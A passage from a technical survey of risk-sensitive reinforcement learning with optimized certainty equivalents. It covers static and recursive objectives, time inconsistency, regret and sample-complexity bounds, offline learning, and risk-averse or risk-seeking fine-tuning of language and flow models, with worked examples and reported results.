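where Z is the return, u(t) = −φ(−t) is concave, and b is the committed amount, earlier written λ. For CVaR, u(t) is min(t, 0)/α and the OCE is the average of the worst fraction α of returns.

### One OCE or one at every step

A static objective applies a single OCE to the whole return. Pérez Mendoza and Godin used a static objective when they trained option-hedging policies on CVaR. A recursive objective applies an OCE at every step, to the next reward plus the value of everything after it. For two rewards, the static value is OCE(r₁ + r₂), and the recursive value is OCE(r₁ + OCE(r₂ | history so far)). The two values are equal for expected return but differ for most OCEs.

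Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) show the difference in a small environment in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. The first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The agent then chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one, which gives 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The table uses CVaR with α = 0.25.

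| Second action | Mean return | Static CVaR | Recursive CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always risky | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Risky after 0, safe after 1 | 1.31 | 0.75 | 0 |

The policy in the last row returns 0 in one run out of eight and 1.5 in all the others, so its worst quarter averages 0.75. The recursive calculation starts from the second step. The worst quarter of the risky action's outcomes averages 0, so a first reward of 0 followed by the risky action is worth 0. The worst quarter of first steps contains only such cases, so the policy's recursive value is 0. This policy therefore ranks above always playing safe under the static objective and below it under the recursive one.

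Under the static objective, the best second action depends on the first reward, although the first reward doesn't affect the reward from the second action. A policy that ignores the first reward has a CVaR of at most 0.5. Choosing the second action at random doesn't help, because mixing two distributions of returns never gives a CVaR above the average of their separate CVaRs.

### Time inconsistency

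An agent that plans for the static objective should gamble if its first reward is 0. If it recalculated the CVaR of its remaining reward at that point, it would get 0 for the risky action and 0.5 for the safe one, so it would abandon the plan. An agent that always recalculates plays safe every time, which is worse under the static objective. This conflict between a plan and the agent's later preferences is called time inconsistency.

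The conflict arises because recalculating after the first reward replaces the threshold b with one suited to the remaining reward alone. Under the original plan, the best b is 1.5. If the first reward is 0, the safe action then leaves a certain shortfall of 1, while the risky action leaves a shortfall of 1.5 only a quarter of the time, or 0.375 on average.

Entropic risk avoids the problem when rewards are summed without discounting. Because exp(−γ(r₁ + r₂)) = exp(−γr₁) exp(−γr₂), the first reward multiplies the result of every later action by the same positive factor and doesn't change how those actions rank. The static and recursive objectives therefore agree.

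For other OCEs, the choice depends on the application. A fund that answers only for its annual result has reason to use the static form. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) points out that the static form may let an agent enter dangerous states as long as the risk of the whole run stays under control, which is unacceptable in many safety-critical applications. The recursive form controls risk at every step but can be far too cautious. With α = 0.05, its value can depend entirely on a sequence of ten unlucky steps, each with a probability of 5%, which happens about once in ten trillion runs.

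A less common formulation pools the rewards from all the steps and applies one OCE to the pool. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses it for both objectives and safety constraints. For a fixed b, the only change is that each reward r becomes b + u(r − b), so a standard algorithm such as PPO can train the policy without tracking past rewards. But a good step can no longer make up for a bad one, which is a drawback when only the total matters.

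### Reducing the static problem to an ordinary one

Wang and colleagues show how to optimise any static OCE with ordinary reinforcement learning. The order of two maximisations doesn't matter, so

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{OCE}_u(Z_\pi)=\max_b\,\Bigl\{b+\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[u(Z_\pi-b)]\Bigr\},$$

where π is the policy and Z_π its return. For a fixed b, the inner problem maximises an ordinary average. The method works as follows.

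1. Choose a starting budget b.
2. Add the remaining budget to the state, and subtract each reward from it as the run proceeds.
3. Pay nothing until the last step, then pay u(last reward − remaining budget), which equals u(Z − b).
4. Train a policy on this modified problem with any ordinary algorithm.
5. Add b to the average payment, and pick the b with the highest total.

The remaining budget is all the policy needs to know about past rewards. In the example, the steps give the following results.

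| b | Best action after 0 | Best action after 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | safe | either | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | risky | either | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | risky | safe | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | risky | risky | −0.25 |

The total is concave in b for a fixed policy, but may not be when the policy adapts to b. In this example, the total falls to 0.33 at b = 0.67, between the first two rows, so a hill-climbing program that starts at 0.5 would never reach 1.5. Wang and colleagues search a grid of budgets instead.

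Adding a running total to the state is an older idea. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) traces it to work on CVaR by Bäuerle and Ott in 2011, which others extended to expected utility. *Stochastic control of optimized certainty equivalents* (2020) enlarges the state similarly for continuous-time systems.

Learning is slow in long tasks if the agent receives the utility only at the end, because it can't tell which action helped. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, instead give the agent the change in utility at each step. In terms of rewards, if x is the budget before a reward r, the agent receives u(r − x) − u(−x). With b = 1.5 in the example, it receives 4 immediately after a first reward of 1, then 2 for the safe action. These amounts always add up to u(Z − b) − u(−b), so the best policy is unchanged.

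The reduction also carries over bounds on regret, the total amount by which an algorithm's policies fall short of the best one over K runs. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the OCE regret is at most the ordinary algorithm's regret multiplied by the largest absolute value of u between −1 and 1. That factor is 1/α for CVaR. For entropic risk it is (exp(γ) − 1)/γ, which is 1.7 at γ = 1 and about 2,200 at γ = 10. The budget makes learning only slightly harder because the rule for updating it is known.

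Chávez and Li bound the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best static value over H steps when a simulator can generate the outcome of any action in any state. The bound grows like H⁴L²/ε² for each state and action, where L is the steepest slope of the transform. With CVaR, halving α doubles L and so quadruples the bound.

Wang and colleagues tested the reduction on the two-step environment with a policy-gradient method and with UCB-VI, an algorithm that explores by assigning optimistic value estimates to actions it has rarely tried. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

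| Objective | Best policy without memory | UCB-VI | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Mean-variance, c = 1 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| Mean-variance, c = 2 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 2 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

As expected, memory helps with every objective except entropic risk. Neural networks trained with PPO and an older method also reached 0.75 for CVaR at α = 0.25. At about 2,000 steps they settled on a policy that ignored the first reward, and they found the better one only at about 8,000. The environment has just two decision points, and Wang and colleagues left robotics and language models to future work. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) introduces DηN, a deep reinforcement-learning agent that combines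 the same kind of extra state with a network that learns the distribution of returns.

### The recursive Bellman equation

The recursive objective needs no budget. Let V_h(s) be the best achievable value from state s at step h. Then

$$V_h(s)=\max_a\,\bigl\{r_h(s,a)+\mathrm{OCE}_u\bigl(V_{h+1}(s')\bigr)\bigr\},$$

where s′ is the random next state and the value after the last step H is zero. This is the usual Bellman equation of reinforcement learning with an OCE in place of the average. A program solves it backwards from the last step, and the resulting policy depends only on the current state and step. It is time-consistent because each step's choice already assumes the choices that the agent will later want to make.

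Xu and colleagues studied an agent that must learn the transition probabilities as it acts. Their algorithm, OCE-VI, estimates these probabilities from past runs, solves the Bellman equation with a bonus for rarely tried actions, and follows the resulting policy for one more run. The bonus at step h is proportional to the size of u(−(H − h)), the penalty for losing the maximum reward available from the remaining steps. A more risk-averse agent gets a larger bonus, and so explores more, because errors in its estimates can have a larger effect on its objective.

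For S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret over K runs is at most of order

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}|u(-(H-h))|\;S\sqrt{AK\prod_{i=1}^{h-1}u'(-(H-i))}.$$

The product arises because an OCE at one step can multiply the weight of a next state by as much as the steepest slope of u, and these factors multiply over several steps. For CVaR, the bound grows roughly like α^(−H/2), which is 3.2 million at α = 0.05 and H = 10.

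Xu and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which no algorithm can beat on every problem. It depends on K and A in the same way as the upper bound, but for CVaR it scales with α only as 1/√α, which is a factor of 4.5 at α = 0.05. For mean-variance too, the upper bound is exponential in the horizon and the lower bound is not. For entropic risk both bounds are exponential, with an exponent of order γH² in the upper bound and γH in the lower bound, although an earlier method specific to entropic risk had already removed the γH² term.

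### Strong risk aversion over a long horizon

Mortensen and Talebi studied tasks with no fixed end, in which each later reward counts for slightly less. The *effective horizon* T is 1/(1 − discount factor), so a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps. They assume access to a simulator, estimate the transition probabilities by sampling every action in every state equally often, and solve the recursive Bellman equation. The number of samples per state and action needed to guarantee a policy within ε of the best grows like T⁴u(−T)²/ε², up to a logarithmic factor.

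| Objective | Size of u(−T) | Order of the sample bound |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | T/α | T⁶/(α²ε²) |
| Monotone mean-variance, c = 0.5 | T + T²/2 | T⁸/ε² |
| Entropic risk | (exp(γT) − 1)/γ | T⁵(exp(γT) − 1)²/(γε²) |
| Worst possible return | infinite | no finite number |

(In the entropic row, the logarithm itself contributes a factor of γT.) For CVaR the bound is a power of T, whereas Xu and colleagues' regret bound contains an exponential. With a simulator, a state the agent reaches once in a million runs is as easy to study as any other, so the product of weights does no harm. An earlier analysis specific to CVaR gives a better power, T⁴. Mortensen and Talebi also prove that the factor 1/α² is unavoidable.

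The last row is a case of a more general result. If u is minus infinity anywhere, no number of samples is enough for every problem, unless the OCE is just the mean. For example, one action may always lead to a good state, while another leads to a bad state once in a million times. Their worst possible returns are far apart, but 1,000 samples of the second action would include no bad state 99.9% of the time. Since the bad state could be even rarer, no fixed sample size is enough to tell such actions apart.

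For entropic risk, exponential growth in sample complexity is unavoidable in the worst case. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) reduced the exponential factor in the upper bound from exp(2γT) to exp(γT), which matches a known lower bound. At T = 100, raising the tilt γ from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies this factor by about 22,000. The factor depends on γT because returns can be as large as T, so a tilt that is mild for one decision can be extreme for a long sequence of them. Tasks without rare, very bad transitions may be much easier.

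### Learning from logged data

A hospital can't let an agent experiment on patients, but it may have records of past treatment. Offline reinforcement learning uses only such records. Its success depends on how well they cover the actions the best policy would take. Coverage is measured by C, the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the best policy takes an action in a state to how often the recorded policy did. If C is 10, there is an action that the best policy takes ten times as often as the recorded policy did in the same state.

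*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* gives algorithms for both objectives. Each subtracts a penalty from the value of rarely recorded actions, so the agent avoids actions it knows little about. The static version also tracks the remaining budget on a grid. With K recorded runs, its policy falls short of the best by at most order

$$H^2L\sqrt{C\,S/K},$$

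plus a small error from the grid. L is again the steepest slope, which is 1/α for CVaR, 1 + 2cH for monotone mean-variance and exp(γH) for entropic risk. Keeping the same guarantee when α falls from 0.1 to 0.05 takes four times as many runs.

The paper's bound for the recursive version has no product of weights, and it can't be right as stated. Suppose a run starts in the first of eleven states. From each of the first ten, it moves to the next with probability 5%, and otherwise moves to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the eleventh state, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Under recursive CVaR with α = 0.05, the value at the start depends only on the choice in that last state. Even with a trillion recorded runs, there is a 90% chance that none reached it, in which case the agent can only guess. A wrong guess lowers the value by 1. But if the recorded policy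 picked its actions evenly, C is only 2, and the bound on the shortfall is about 0.005 before constants and logarithms.

Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, include a term for this difficulty. Their upper bound divides by the frequency with which the best policy visits its rarest state. Their lower bound lacks that term but confirms the exponential cost. Up to constants, the records must contain at least

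$$\frac{S\,C\,T}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}\bigl(e^{\gamma T}+e^{-\gamma T}-2\bigr)$$

transitions. As γ goes to 0, this becomes SCT³/ε², the known requirement for expected return. At γT = 1 it is 9% higher than that, at 5 about six times as high, at 10 about 220 times and at 20 about 1.2 million times. A developer with a fixed set of records therefore has a practical upper limit on the tilt.

### Exponential utility in practice

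In *Beyond Expectation*, Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the recursive form of entropic risk. The agent's critic estimates a policy's value. The rest of the agent tries a small change to all the policy's parameters in a random direction and in the opposite direction, then moves them towards whichever version has the higher estimated value. The critic is linear in a small set of features, so the experiments test exponential utility more than they test deep networks.

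The critic has to estimate the logarithm of an average exponential from single transitions, so its estimate is biased for the same reason as the plug-in estimate. Jonnalagadda and colleagues replace the logarithm with a lower bound that uses a learned model of the next state. But they train this model to match the real transitions, and they acknowledge that the critic then does ordinary value learning with an altered reward. The change to the reward depends on the entropy of the next state, which measures how unpredictable that state is.

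Ignoring the discount, the altered reward in the original units is r plus the entropy divided by γ. A risk-averse agent with γ = 0.01 gets a bonus of about 100 for each unit of entropy, and a risk-seeking agent with γ = −0.01 gets a penalty of the same size. This is close to the opposite of what the names suggest. Because the entropy term grows in size as the tilt γ approaches zero, differences between tilts in the experiments may reflect this term as much as any attitude to risk.

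In CliffWalking, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff, the risk-averse agent stayed farthest from the edge. Over five training runs, its final path averaged 17.0 steps, compared with 15.5 for the risk-neutral agent and 15.0 for the risk-seeking one. The risk-averse agent's path varied the most between runs and the risk-seeking agent's did not vary, as expected from an entropy bonus for the first and an entropy penalty for the second. However, an older algorithm without this critic showed the same pattern.

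In a second test, agents controlled insulin for a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes, using only the current blood glucose level. The agent with γ = 0.01 kept glucose stable, while one trained with a standard risk-neutral algorithm drove it to zero. The test covered only one patient profile, and the two agents also used different training algorithms.

The third test involved trading ten large US shares and a proxy for the rest of the market. Training used prices from 2013 to 2019, and evaluation used prices from 2021 to 2023. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its standard deviation.

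| Agent | Total return | Largest fall from a peak | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, γ = 0.1 | +46% | 24.9% | −0.86 |
| Risk-averse, γ = 0.05 | +24% | 13.4% | −0.40 |
| Risk-averse, γ = 0.01 | +22% | 23.1% | 0.06 |
| Risk-neutral | −90% | 129.8% | −0.68 |
| Risk-seeking, γ = −0.01 | −85% | 213.1% | −1.48 |
| DSAC with CVaR | +47% | 19.1% | 0.66 |

All three risk-averse agents made a profit, while the risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents lost most of their money on heavily leveraged positions. Falls can exceed 100% because the calculation doesn't compound returns. The top two rows are puzzling because, in a single run, a positive compounded return requires a positive average return and so a positive Sharpe ratio. These figures may be averages over runs with very different outcomes, which would make the +46% unreliable.

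Jonnalagadda and colleagues used 2020 prices to select γ = 0.01. The best comparison method, DSAC with CVaR, learns the whole distribution of returns and beat the agent with γ = 0.01 on all three measures. Jonnalagadda and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their method's advantage is its single adjustable parameter.

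## Fine-tuning language and generative models

A language model answers a prompt by writing tokens, which are words or parts of words, one after another. It draws each token at random from probabilities it computes, so one prompt can produce many responses. After a model has been trained on large amounts of text, developers usually fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, in which the model is the policy and each complete response receives a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. In mathematics, the reward can come from a program that checks the final answer and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The usual objective is the average reward minus a drift penalty, which is η times the relative entropy between the fine-tuned model and the reference model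 it started from.

An OCE can replace the average over sampled prompts, over sampled responses or, in some systems, over the several criteria used to score each response. Suppose the model always gets a reward of 1 on half of all prompts and 0 on the other half. The rewards for each prompt don't vary, so averaging the per-prompt CVaRs gives 0.5 at any α, the same as the mean. A single CVaR over all prompts and responses is 0 at α = 0.5. Applying an OCE to each prompt therefore guards against occasional bad responses, but not against a kind of prompt that the model always gets wrong.

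### Penalising the worst responses

In a classifier, a training step changes the loss on each example, and the slope of the transform sets the example's weight. In fine-tuning, the reward of a given response is fixed, and a step changes how probable the response is. Leaving aside the drift penalty, the gradient of a reward OCE at its best b is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\bigr],$$

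where r is the reward and π(y) the probability of response y. The height of u now matters, not its slope.

Suppose a model's responses to one prompt are excellent, good or harmful. At α = 0.2, the best b is 8 and the CVaR is 4, compared with a mean of 7.8. The last two columns show how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each kind of response, relative to the average response.

| Response | Share | Reward | Push, mean reward | Push, CVaR |
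|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 30% | 10 | +2.2 | +4 |
| Good | 60% | 8 | +0.2 | +4 |
| Harmful | 10% | 0 | −7.8 | −36 |

CVaR pushes much harder against the harmful responses, but it no longer distinguishes excellent responses from good ones.

In 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues applied this objective to language models in a method called Risk-Averse RLHF. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as sampling responses, ranking them by reward and updating the model on the low-reward ones. Its objective is a true, risk-averse OCE over the responses to one prompt. The developer has to fix α before training.

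Liu and colleagues keep the same objective but train a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose its value later.

1. Draw a batch of prompts and a risk level α for each.
2. Have the model write several responses to each prompt at that α.
3. Predict the threshold b from the prompt and α with a separate network.
4. Update the model with the transformed rewards, and move the predicted threshold towards the point where a fraction α of rewards lie below it.

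This is the joint descent described earlier, with a different threshold for each prompt. The model depends on α through a small network that mixes five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, which adds about 1% to its parameters. Stating the risk level in the prompt worked less well.

The main tests used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows the CVaR of a harmlessness score on a safety task at other levels.

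| Training | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF at 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The conditioned model nearly matches the separately trained ones, but so does the single model trained at α = 0.1, which is never more than 0.10 behind them. Users therefore have little reason to change α on this task. The case for an adjustable α is stronger on a task of writing positive film reviews, where the conditioned model scored 0.90 at α = 0.8 and the model trained at α = 0.1 scored 0.79, although the standard deviations were 0.20 or more.

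The cautious model, trained at 0.1, also scored lower on the better part of its responses. Subtracting one tail average from the next in the safety figures implies that its responses between the 60th and 80th percentiles scored about 9.4, compared with about 12.3 for the model trained at 0.9. This fits the example above, in which CVaR gives no credit for doing better than the threshold.

### Risk at each token

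Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses without a reward model, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one than it is under the reference model. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from a recursive, risk-averse objective in which the random quantity is the next token. The objective applies CVaR or entropic risk at every position to the value of what may follow.

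The method is built from OCEs, but its final loss is a DPO loss with an extra term for drift from the reference model, not an OCE of the reward. At each position, the extra term applies the risk measure to the log ratio of the reference model's next-token probabilities to the trained model's, then sums the results over positions. If a plain average replaced the risk measure, the result at each position would be the relative entropy.

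Suppose the reference model gives two tokens 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%. The log ratios of reference to trained probabilities are −0.59 and 1.61, with an average of 0.51. A cautious measure of drift at α = 0.5 should pick 1.61. But Zhang and colleagues define their risk measures for gains, where low values are bad, so the printed formula gives −0.59 and needs a change of sign to produce the intended measure. They report a better balance between preference performance and drift on three datasets, but it is hard to say what produced it without knowing which sign their program used.

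### A soft minimum over criteria

A medical answer can be well written and leave out the most important advice. If the reward is an average over criteria, good style can make up for the omission. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, replace this average with a soft minimum. They first standardise each criterion across the responses to a prompt, so that its scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A response with standardised scores Z₁ to Z_M then gets

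$$-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-\gamma Z_j}\right).$$

This is the reward form of entropic risk, where the randomness comes from the choice of criterion. It is an OCE, but it is risk-averse only across criteria. Training then treats the results like ordinary rewards, so a bad response gets no extra weight for being rare.

If one response scores 1, 1, 1 and −3 on four criteria and another scores 0 on all four, both average 0. With γ = 1, the soft minimum is −1.67 for the first and 0 for the second.

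The main experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on medical prompts, using another language model to judge responses against 5 to 17 criteria per prompt. The test set was HealthBench, which has 5,000 medical questions. The table shows averages over five training runs of the 14-billion-parameter model. "Best" is the highest HealthBench score among six checkpoints in each run, so it overstates every method's performance.

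| Reward | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Average of standardised criteria (GDPO) | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Lowest standardised criterion | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| RVPO, γ rising from 0.5 to 2 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

RVPO clearly beats GDPO, the averaging method it modifies. Its lead over a single overall score is 0.012 at the best checkpoint, which is within the variation between runs. RVPO kept its gains through the end of training, while GDPO lost most of its own.

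Applying the criteria's priority weights after standardising may be a simpler way to achieve much of this. Standardising removes weights applied beforehand, because multiplying a criterion by a constant doesn't affect its standardised score. In single runs at 7 billion parameters, this change raised GDPO's final score from 0.026 to 0.213, compared with 0.204 for RVPO. Results were also sensitive to γ. A schedule from 1 to 2 instead of 0.5 to 2 gave a final score of 0.000.

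### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

Safe RLHF, an existing method, trains a cost model for harmfulness alongside the reward model and keeps the average cost below a limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare entire cost distributions instead. One distribution is stochastically smaller than another if it is no higher at any quantile. Their method, RAD, pools costs over prompts and responses and requires

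$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\bigl(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q),\,0\bigr)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where Q_ref and Q_θ are the cost quantiles of the reference model and the trained model, and the weights w express the developer's attitude to risk.

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of quantiles that puts more weight on higher costs. CVaR is one, with all its weight on the top fraction α. Most of the others average several CVaRs and are not OCEs, so RAD is only related to OCE training. RAD is risk-averse when it puts more weight on higher costs.

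The constraint counts only improvements, so a model can meet it even if its average cost rises. Suppose the weights are equal, κ = 10, and every reference response has a cost of 0. A model with costs of −20 on half its responses and 100 on the other half meets the constraint, although its average cost is 40. Chittepu and colleagues prove that meeting the constraint lowers the chosen risk measure by at least κ if no quantile gets worse, and say that deteriorations typically fade as training converges.

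The paper's own cost model classified 93% of a 3-billion-parameter model's responses as safe after Safe RLHF, 97% after RAD with CVaR weights and 92% after RAD with equal weights. The CVaR version had a lower helpfulness score from the reward model and a higher average cost. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, the CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons against Safe RLHF, lost 24.9% and tied the rest, with a separate language model as the judge. This difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Some other weightings did slightly better.

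### Favouring rare correct solutions

When a mathematics problem has a reliable checker, one correct answer among many attempts can be valuable. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Fine-tuning on average reward often raises pass@1 by making already likely solutions more likely, but it can reduce pass@k for large k below the original model's.

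Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, maximise (1/γ) log E[exp(γr)] over the responses to each prompt. This objective is risk-seeking because γ is positive. Maximising it is equivalent to minimising the inverted entropic risk of the loss −r, which is an inverted OCE. As γ grows from zero, the objective moves from the mean reward towards the highest reward.

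In one example, a model gives a decent answer with reward 0.6 on 90% of attempts, a useless one with reward 0 on 9%, and the best one with reward 1 on 1%. If the model has one adjustable score per answer, a small step on average reward makes the best answer less probable. The decent answer is also above average and comes up 90 times as often, so its score rises faster and takes probability from the others. The best answer still loses probability at γ = 2 but gains it at γ = 4. In an experiment with 100 possible actions and a policy that started near a reward of 0.6, Jiang and colleagues found that training reached the best reward of 1 only when γ was at least 4. They also prove that progress slows again once γ is too large.

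With right-or-wrong rewards, the transform also changes how much each prompt counts. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the objective for that prompt is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\bigl(1+p\,(e^{\gamma}-1)\bigr),$$

and its slope in p is the prompt's weight. For large γ this weight is nearly proportional to 1/p. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, prove that the entropic family runs from ordinary training, with equal weights, to a method called MaxRL, which maximises the average logarithm of the solve rate. The table sets the weight of a prompt with a 50% solve rate to 1. GRPO is a widely used method that compares each response with others to the same prompt, and its original version divides by the standard deviation of their rewards.

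| Solve rate | Average reward | Original GRPO | Entropic, γ = 2 | Entropic, γ = 8 | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 48 | 50 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.7 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

An objective that is risk-seeking across responses is risk-averse across prompts, because it gives more weight to the prompts on which the model does worst. A transform that is risk-averse across responses has the opposite effect. With CVaR at α = 0.2, a prompt's value is zero until the model solves it more than 80% of the time, so prompts it solves less often provide no gradient.

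Jiang and colleagues compared their method, RS-GRPO, with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives pass@1 and pass@32, averaged over six sets of competition-style problems.

| Model | Original | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7% / 30.5% | 21.4% / 37.5% | 21.3% / 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9% / 28.7% | 26.6% / 45.3% | 28.6% / 48.3% |
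| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8% / 38.4% | 27.7% / 48.1% | 30.3% / 53.1% |

RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by 3 to 5 points with little or no loss in pass@1. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a method designed specifically for pass@k reached 51.0% on pass@32 but only 26.2% on pass@1. On the same model, RS-GRPO moved 8% of problems from never solved to sometimes solved, and 3% from sometimes solved to never solved. It also made the model less reliable on a few easy problems, with 3% going from always solved to usually solved and 1% from usually solved to always solved. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, RS-GRPO did not beat the original model at high k.

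CurveRL is not an OCE. It weights each prompt by comparing the prompt's solve rate with those of recent prompts. The weight is the density of prompts with about the same rate, divided by the share with that rate or lower. If 40% of recent prompts have the lowest recorded rate, their weight is 0.4/0.4 = 1. If 10% share a mid-range rate and 80% are at or below it, the weight at that rate is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. This weighting favours hard prompts, and it especially favours prompts with common solve rates.

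Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and averaged the results over five benchmarks. Pass@1 was 16.1% for GRPO, 16.9% for MaxRL and 17.1% for CurveRL. Pass@64 was 32.6%, 37.7% and 39.9% respectively, compared with 33.8% for the original model. They did not test the entropic family at a finite γ, so their closest evidence about it is the MaxRL result, which agrees with that of Jiang and colleagues.

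### Images, molecules and flows

A flow model generates an image or a molecule by starting from random noise and moving it along a learned velocity field. Developers can fine-tune it on a reward much as they would a language model. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, De Santi and colleagues, 2026) covers both tails of the reward distribution over generated samples. The CVaR of the lowest rewards is a true OCE and suits a developer who wants few bad images. The average of the highest rewards is an inverted OCE and suits a chemist who needs one excellent molecule.

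An earlier method had to fine-tune the model repeatedly, because the threshold depends on the model and the model on the threshold. Wang and colleagues found a way to compute the threshold first. For a fixed b, the best fine-tuned distribution has a known form, the original distribution times the exponential of the transformed reward divided by η. Substituting it leaves a problem in b alone, which for the lowest rewards is to maximise

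$$b+\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[\exp\left(-\frac{\max(b-r,\,0)}{\alpha\eta}\right)\right].$$

The average is over samples from the original model, so the developer can generate and score them once, find b, and then fine-tune once with −max(b − r, 0)/α as the reward.

Suppose the original rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 10, α = 0.2 and η = 2. The worst fifth of the original samples lie below 2, but the formula gives b = 8.4, the reward below which the worst fifth of the *fine-tuned* model's samples will lie. After ideal fine-tuning, CVaR is 8.0, compared with 5.1 after fine-tuning on the average reward with the same η. Part of that gain comes from more drift, because the factor 1/α strengthens the reward relative to the penalty. The relative entropy is 1.41 instead of 0.65, so a fair comparison would match the drift rather than η. Wang and colleagues applied the risk-averse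 version to text-to-image generation and the risk-seeking one to molecular design.

Ramezani and Englard used an OCE earlier, when a flow model first learns from data. They apply entropic risk to the squared error of the model's velocity over random training pairs, each consisting of a noise sample and a data point. This objective is a true OCE and is risk-averse, but it involves no reward. It is meant to preserve rare branches. If 90% of the paths through a point have velocity 0 and 10% have velocity 1, minimizing squared error gives a velocity of 0.10. Minimizing entropic risk at that point with γ = 1 gives about 0.18, which is closer to the rare branch but matches neither branch. The tests used only synthetic data.

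### Finding the rare bad response

Risk-averse fine-tuning is difficult mainly because the model seldom produces the responses that the objective targets. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that training directly lowers a bad response's probability only when the model samples it. A response with a probability of one in a million would occur thousands of times over billions of queries in use, but 100,000 training samples have less than a 10% chance of including it. A smaller α does not help, because the transform acts only on responses in the batch. The problem also gets worse as training succeeds, because bad responses become rarer.

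Their answer, RePULSe, is to train a second language model to find bad responses. Each step does the following.

1. Sample responses from the main model and take an ordinary step on the average reward.
2. Sample responses from the second model, and weight them so that they approximate the distribution proportional to π(y) exp(−γr(y)).
3. Lower the main model's probability of these responses.
4. Train the second model towards the same distribution, with a loss that favours covering many kinds of bad response over finding one.

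Zhao and colleagues present the third part as an added penalty, but it has a close link to the OCE. The distribution in the second part is the worst-case reweighting from the dual form of entropic risk. Differentiating the risk-averse entropic objective gives

$$\nabla\left(-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[e^{-\gamma r}\bigr]\right) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{bad}}\bigl[\nabla\log\pi(y)\bigr],$$

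where the average on the right is over that distribution. With perfect samples, the penalty would therefore be a step on entropic risk over the responses to one prompt. A weighted average of the mean and an OCE is also an OCE, so the whole update would, up to scale, follow a true one. In practice the samples are approximate, and the method is only related to an OCE.

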